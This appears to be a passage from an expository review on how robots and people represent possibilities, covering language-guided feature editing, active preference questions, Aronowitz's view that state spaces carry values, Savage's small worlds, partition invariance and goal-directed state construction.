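If a robot can't explain a person's push and so learns less from it, the robot is still too close to the person's body. Bobu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it to its model. Language models have since made this much easier, because people can often say in a few words what a demonstration shows only indirectly.

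*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that edits a robot's features in response to conversational corrections. Suppose the robot carries coffee over a laptop, and someone says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature, in this case distance from the laptop, and writes code to compute it. It then broadens the feature to cover electronics in general and removes features that don't matter for the task, such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot learns the weights of the edited features from demonstrations.

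In grid-world tests that required all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. An earlier method that only adds features scored 0.69, and one that starts with a long list of features and only removes them scored 0.83. A language model that rewrote the whole list in one step scored 0.78. Over a series of corrections to a simulated arm, the other methods got worse as they collected irrelevant features. Twelve people who typed corrections to a simulated arm rated FLEX significantly higher than both single-edit methods for understanding what they meant.

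The researchers assigned the preferences in that study and chose widely shared ones, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX breaks down when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. The tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and a current one would probably write better features. But no model can infer from common sense that the wooden bowl belonged to somebody's grandmother. FLEX also uses language only to decide which features matter, so it ignores the words "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop."

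### Asking about the features the robot has

A robot with the right features can still learn the wrong weights, because many rewards fit the same demonstrations. In that case, the robot can represent the person's goal but has misidentified it, so better evidence can help. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with spoken instructions about what to focus on, and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier language-based methods.

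The robot can also work out what to ask. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that people keep a feature steady when they attend to it. Suppose someone carries a cup past a laptop five times, at distances of 30, 31, 29, 30 and 30 centimetres, and past another person at 10, 45, 25, 60 and 20 centimetres. The variance is 0.5 for the laptop and about 408 for the person. The robot compares these variances with simulations in which it knows which features the demonstrator cared about, and concludes that the demonstrator either doesn't mind how close the cup gets to people or wasn't thinking about it.

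To find out which, the robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 participants, this raised the normalized reward by 0.021 on average. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without giving a reason, and by 0.016 when it showed its current behaviour before asking. These changes are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference between naming the feature and each alternative was statistically significant.

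*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), by the same team, replaces the extra demonstrations with easier questions. The robot shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. Before asking, it sorts its features into three groups. It keeps what it learned about the weights of features the person demonstrated well, discards what it learned about the weights of neglected features, and sets the weights of features that a language model classifies as irrelevant close to zero. It then chooses the pair of trajectories whose comparison should be most informative, and these will usually differ in a neglected feature. It can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

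In simulation, the adjusted beliefs gave results 13.0% better than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 participants, the adjusted beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than using either alone. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of its features in that study, so it doesn't test how wrong sorting affects real users. In the simulations, the robot started from a worse position when it wrongly treated a well-demonstrated feature as neglected.

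Explanations can also stop helping. When only one feature needed attention, results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers taught the robot about the neglected feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest.

Both methods assume that someone has supplied a list of candidate features. If distance from the person's body isn't on the list, the robot can't measure how much that distance varied across the demonstrations, so it never asks about it. Explanations may even hide the omission by directing people's attention elsewhere. A similar problem arises when the language model wrongly dismisses a listed feature. The feature's weight starts near zero, and while the robot uses explanations, it assumes that people's answers don't depend on that feature, so no number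 of answers can raise the weight.

The robot therefore needs a new feature before targeted questions can help it learn a goal outside its hypothesis space, but the methods could be used in sequence. A low β could prompt the robot to ask what is wrong, a language model could turn the reply into a feature, and comparisons could determine the feature's weight. If a known feature happened to explain the person's behaviour, β would stay high and the robot would not ask, so the person would have to notice the problem and speak up. The second step would also depend on the robot's state space, because a language model can write code for distance from a person's body only if the robot's state records where that body is.

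## Whether the way an agent divides possibilities is itself part of what it values

In most of the examples so far, the goal and the space were separate. The designer cared about the vase, the robot's model left it out, and the question was whether that model could represent the designer's goal. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that in people the two are not separate. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks or feels that she should keep meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she still counts her days from sunset. Aronowitz claims that Masha still values part of her former religious life, and that these values survive in the way she divides up her options.

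### The question an agent asks

A state space determines which problem an agent is solving. A Markov decision process assigns values and probabilities only to the states and actions it includes, so two agents in the same situation can face different problems with different best solutions. Aronowitz describes two friends playing tic-tac-toe. The experienced player thinks of a state as the board plus the overall score, because people take more risks when they are ahead. The novice also watches her opponent's face for a wince. They may choose different moves even if both want only to win.

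Failing to ask a question is different from lacking a concept. Someone who has never heard of jai alai can't ask "should I play jai alai?", but most people who have heard of it don't ask either. The vase-blind robot lacked the concept of a vase, whereas Masha knows what spicy food is and would understand the question "spicy or mild?". She doesn't ask it when she plans lunch, so she may eat something different than if she had.

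Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. He is buying windows and asks himself whether to get single or double panes. Suppose the four kinds of window are equally common and kill this many birds a year:

| | Clear | Visibly coated |
|---|---|---|
| Single pane | 10 | 2 |
| Double pane | 9 | 1 |

Single-pane windows kill 6 birds on average and double-pane windows kill 5, so Hamza orders double-pane windows and takes whichever the shop sends, clear or coated. If he had compared clear windows with coated ones instead, he would have seen averages of 9.5 and 1.5 and ordered coated windows. He knows that coatings matter and his goal covers every window in the shop, so the goal is inexpressible only in the space of possibilities he is using for this decision.

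### Aronowitz's argument

Aronowitz is arguing against the view that an agent's values consist entirely of explicit quantities, such as the rewards in a reinforcement learner. Her argument has five steps:

1. The way people divide possibilities carries information about values that nobody could work out from their current explicit values.
2. This information has intelligible causes, such as a person's upbringing or language, so it isn't just random error.
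3. If the division merely reflected explicit values, those values would be its cause and the best guide to it.
4. In people they are neither.
5. The best explanation is that the division is itself part of how people value things.

The evidence for the first two steps comes mostly from research on how people split experience into events. Some boundaries, such as the one between indoors and outdoors, are nearly universal, but others vary with language. In an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press the key when something changed direction, which is also where French tends to use a new verb and German doesn't. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on cases like Masha's, where the boundaries come from abandoned values. She infers that such cases exist from the fact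 that people store event boundaries in memory, and memories don't always change when people learn something new.

A defender of explicit values can reply that a good state space follows from what an agent wants and believes. The *value of a representation* is the utility of acting on the best plan one can make with it, minus a penalty for the effort of using it. Imagine three robots in hedge mazes. One trims the hedges and needs to represent their height. Another finds its way out and needs only a floor plan. The third clears obstacles from the paths and needs to represent where they are and what they weigh. Someone who saw only the three state spaces could guess which robot each belonged to, but the spaces would add nothing to the robots' values, because the designer derived the spaces from the rewards.

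Aronowitz accepts this account of the maze robots but denies that it describes people, whose divisions also come from habit, culture and memory. People would also be unwise to derive a new space every time their values changed. They would have to recalculate the best division, translate everything they had learned into it, and perhaps translate it all back if the old values returned.

This is a good argument for the first four steps, but the fifth is harder to accept. We can infer a maze robot's goal from its state space only by assuming that its designer chose the space to serve that goal, and Aronowitz denies that people's spaces arise this way. It seems more natural to say that French and German speakers have different habits than to conclude, by the same method, that French speakers care more about changes of direction. We can learn from Masha's question what she used to value, but she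 may still ask it out of habit.

Aronowitz makes a better argument, based on the philosopher Seidman's idea that caring about someone partly consists in drawing the right distinctions. If a man says he cares about his sister but never asks himself how his plans will affect her, we may doubt that he cares as much as he says. On this view, if Hamza keeps overlooking what matters to birds, he is ambivalent about them. He could resolve the conflict by asking better questions or by admitting that he cares less than he thought.

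The way an agent divides possibilities can also influence what it values. Zaid starts out indifferent to birds, but he spends a lot of time with a brother who knows all about them and picks up his brother's way of dividing possibilities. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, because it is better to have coherent values. On the explicit view, he has simply adopted a state space that doesn't suit him. Aronowitz isn't sure her verdict is intuitive, but she likes it because it shows how people might improve their values by learning about the world.

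One way to test these cases is to point out the missing distinction. If Hamza immediately changes his order, his explicit values governed his choices all along, apart from a lapse of attention. If Masha would go out of her way to avoid a cheeseburger, she has more than a habit. Otherwise, whether her question counts as a value depends largely on what we mean by "value". It counts if values are whatever explains people's choices once we know their beliefs, but not if values are what people would endorse on reflection.

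### Savage's small worlds

Aronowitz restricts her argument to agents with limited computing power. For the ideal agents Richard Jeffrey described, the way they divide possibilities doesn't affect the value of any option. In Leonard Savage's theory, the best-known alternative, it can.

In Savage's theory, an act leads to an outcome in each state of the world. The act's expected utility is the average utility of these outcomes, weighted by the probability of each state. An outcome has the same utility in every state. Ideally, the states would settle everything the agent cares about for the rest of its life. Savage called a set of states this detailed the grand world. Real people use *small worlds*, which leave out most of this detail.

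Suppose someone is planning a day by the sea. A swim is worth 10 if the sea is calm and 0 if it is rough, a museum visit is worth 2, and a walk is worth 4.5. Half of all days are dry. The sea is calm on 90% of dry days and 10% of wet ones, so a swim is worth an average of 9 on a dry day and 1 on a wet day.

| Plan | If dry | If wet | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim whatever the weather | swim | swim | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 |
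| Swim only if it is dry | swim | museum | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5 |
| Walk | walk | walk | 4.5 |

The best plan is to swim only if it is dry. In a small world that includes the rain but not the sea, "a swim" must have a single utility u, so the plans are worth u, 0.5u + 1 and 4.5. The second plan, swimming only if it is dry, beats the first only if u is less than 2, but then it is worth less than 2 and loses to the walk. So no value of u makes the best plan rank first under the coarser description.

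Savage knew of the difficulty and wrote that he couldn't state criteria for choosing a small world. He thought the choice might depend on judgment and experience. He tried to define a satisfactory small world, but was unhappy with the definition because nobody could check whether a small world met it without "taking the grand world much too seriously". *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) notes that Savage later connected his discussion of small worlds with the assumption that causes the trouble here, that an outcome's utility doesn't depend on the state.

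On Savage's view, making more considerations explicit can't change which act is best, because an ideal agent has already taken everything into account implicitly. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) accepts that it can, and recommends enlarging the small world as deliberation goes on. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, similarly emphasizes that people construct their small worlds. He regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy with a game of chance, which may or may not be convincing.

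### What Jeffrey's invariance does and doesn't cover

Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem because its averaging rule gives an act the same value however the agent divides the possibilities. For the plan to swim only if it is dry, dividing the possibilities by whether it rains gives 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5. The agent could instead divide them by whether the sea is calm or rough. On calm days the plan leads to a swim 90% of the time and to the museum otherwise, so it is worth 9.2. On rough days it leads to a bad swim 10% of the time and to the museum otherwise, so it is worth 1.8. The average is again 0.5 × 9.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 5.5.

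In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) argues that any reasonable theory of choice must have this property, *partition invariance*, because people only ever face small-world decisions. Savage's formula is sure to be right only if the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. Joyce also shows how to make causal decision theory partition invariant. That theory judges acts by what they would bring about rather than by what they are evidence for.

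In some theories of risk, the value of a gamble depends on how finely its outcomes are described. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2017) examines Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which starts with a gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the probability. Suppose a gamble pays 0, 1 or 2 with equal chances. Its value is then (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. If we merge the outcomes 0 and 1 into one and give it their risk-weighted value, (1/2)² × 1 = 1/4, the gamble is worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. An agent offered a certain 0.5 instead would take the gamble under the finer description but refuse it under the coarser one.

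Buchak's theory, which is meant to justify certain cautious choices, requires outcomes to include everything the agent cares about. Thoma and Weisberg object that this requirement can stop the theory from justifying those choices. For example, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three amounts, Buchak's theory also ranks the certain $1 million higher, by 1 to 0.9901. But a life can go well or badly with any of these amounts, so Thoma and Weisberg replaced each single utility with a bell curve around it, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The gamble then ranked higher, by about 0.900 to 0.887.

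Partition invariance applies only to different ways of grouping the propositions an agent already has. An agent with no proposition about the sea can't work out that a swim is worth 9 on average on dry days and 1 on wet ones, so it would have to learn those averages in some other way.

Invariance also applies only to the value of each option and doesn't determine which options the agent considers. "Order double panes" leads to 5 dead birds on average no matter how Hamza divides the possibilities. He makes the wrong choice because "order coated windows" isn't on his list. An ideal agent would list every option, but Hamza can list only some of them.

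### Evidence that people fit their models to their goals

Experiments suggest that people simplify a problem to suit what they want, at least in simple tasks. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) asked people to steer a dot through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had a start, a goal and seven obstacles, all visible from the outset, and participants earned a small bonus for reaching the goal without delay.

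Ho and colleagues predicted which obstacles people would bother to think about. Their model chooses a set of obstacles c to include and maximizes

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

Here π_c is the best plan for a maze that contains only the obstacles in c, |c| is the number of those obstacles, and U(π_c) is how well the plan does in the real maze, where each step lowers the score by 1. Suppose overlooking an obstacle would add three steps. Including it lowers the score by 1 but avoids losing 3, so the model includes it. The model leaves out an obstacle that makes no difference to the plan, even if it is close to the route.

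In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The researchers sorted the 84 obstacles into those the model would probably include and those it would probably leave out. These groups largely matched the obstacles with high and low average awareness, respectively (effect size w = 0.52).

To test whether people simply remembered whatever was near their path, the researchers designed four mazes in which some obstacles mattered for planning but lay far from the best route, and hid the obstacles once people started to move. Afterwards, people saw two obstacles and said which one had been in the maze. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence, even after the researchers accounted for the memories of two other groups. One group had looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated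 task, and the other had followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's path without having to plan.

In another version, people could see an obstacle only while they held the mouse over it. The model predicted which obstacles they looked at and for how long. Across the planning experiments, which involved 825 people, Ho and colleagues compared their model with ten other predictors, including standard search algorithms and distance from the goal. They ranked the predictors by how much worse the fit became when each was removed, and their model came first or second on every measure. In the first experiment, an obstacle's distance from the path people had taken mattered more.

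This is strong evidence that goals influence what people include in a plan, but it bears only indirectly on Aronowitz's claim. The simplified models have the same states, actions and utilities as the full maze, and leave out only some of the ways movement can fail. Someone who ignores an obstacle still has a separate state for each square and can still represent the goal. The mazes were also new, and the experimenters had set the goal only minutes before, so old values had little chance to interfere, whereas Masha has been planning lunches all her life.

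### Building states from goals

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, propose that an agent's goals create its states. A hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, while a cold person sorts the same objects by whether they give heat. Like Bowling and colleagues, they define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Distributions that are equally good for the goal belong to the same *telic state*.

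A goal always passes the constant-on-cells test in a space built this way, because each cell contains only things that are equally good under that goal. But the space may still be too coarse for pursuing the goal. If the cells group physical situations, for example, an agent that wants only to leave a building needs two cells, "inside" and "outside", to represent its goal. It can't use those cells to work out which way to turn at the next corner. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their clustering discards information and that the resulting states need not be Markov.

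They illustrate the idea with rats that chose between two wells after smelling an odour. For each rat, they estimated how much it cared about larger drinks, shorter delays, and the right-hand well over the left. The fit between estimated goals and choices was closer for the rats than for random choices analysed in the same way. This shows that the rats preferred larger and earlier drinks, but it doesn't show that they divided their experiences into telic states. More relevant evidence is that one rat's reaction times were correlated with its estimated telic state, but the paper reports this analysis for only that rat.

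In this theory, a goal also depends on observations and actions that the theory takes as given. It ranks distributions over them, so it can merge different experiences but can't split one. If a rat's observations didn't include the size of the drink, no goal could create a telic state for large drinks.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, deny that rewards explain how agents construct states. They point to actions that organize an agent's surroundings, such as clearing a desk before work, writing an address in a notebook, or turning a Tetris piece on the screen instead of in one's head. These actions bring no reward in themselves, though they may lead to reward later. A learner without a Markov state will have trouble detecting that connection, because the standard learning rule treats whatever the state leaves out as noise. Harutyunyan and colleagues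 conclude that agents need a second principle, *coherence*, which is a good fit between the agent and its environment.

They sketch this principle mathematically. In many learners, the value of an action is a sum of features, each multiplied by a weight. They interpret the features as how the environment appears to the agent and the weights as what the agent values. If both are complex numbers, each has an angle as well as a size. A feature of size 2 and a weight of size 3 contribute 6 to the real part of the value if their angles match, 3 if the angles differ by 60 degrees, and nothing if they differ by 90. Value would therefore depend on how well the way the agent sees things fits what it cares about, which resembles Aronowitz's view.

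The proposal is conceptual and has no experiments. Its negative argument also doesn't fully support its conclusion. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that clearing the desk may well increase reward in the end, and something can be hard to learn from reward without serving another purpose. But current practice supports a more modest version of the claim. Designers of learned world models routinely train encoders to reconstruct or predict without using any reward, and the encoder that lost track of the red ball shows that an encoder trained this way may not suit the goal.

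### Whether the dependence is circular

It may seem circular that goals shape the state space and the state space limits goals, partly because "state space" can mean two things. It can mean all the distinctions an agent can draw, or only those it uses for the decision at hand. The distinctions it can draw limit which goals it can have, and its goals help select which of these distinctions it uses. Hamza can distinguish clear from coated glass, so his concern for birds could have led him to use that distinction.

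An agent's stock of distinctions changes over time through a feedback loop. Its present goal affects which distinctions it learns and keeps, and these limit the goals it can have later. Each step depends on an earlier one, so the dependence isn't circular, but it can do lasting damage. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, people could see every obstacle in each new maze, whatever they had ignored in the one before. But if a robot's encoder has discarded information about a vase because only parcels mattered to its goal, a new goal about vases won't restore that information without retraining.

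Working out which representation is best involves a more serious circularity. Ho and colleagues calculate the value of each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of obstacles by testing the resulting plan in the real maze. This takes far more computation than planning once with every obstacle included. They don't suggest that people do this, and they leave open how people find good simplifications. Savage had the same problem when he judged small worlds by the grand world. Harutyunyan and colleagues add that if an agent treats the choice of representation as another decision to optimize, it needs a representation for that decision too, and so on without end.

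An agent can avoid the regress only by taking some of its divisions from elsewhere, such as past tasks, other people or its own built-in tendencies. This supports Aronowitz's claim that people's state spaces can't simply follow from their current values, but it doesn't show that the inherited divisions are values.

Goals can also help an agent acquire new distinctions, within limits. If Hamza had never heard of window coatings but counted the dead birds under each window, he would notice that far more died at some windows than at others, and his concern for birds would give him a reason to find out why. The vase-blind robot receives +10 for every delivery, so it has no sign that the cell "delivered" merges two different outcomes. If an inspector deducted points for breakages, a robot with fixed cells still couldn't learn the distinction, but one that could revise its cells would have a reason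 to look for what made its rewards vary. The reward can prompt this search because the inspector who sets it can see the vase.
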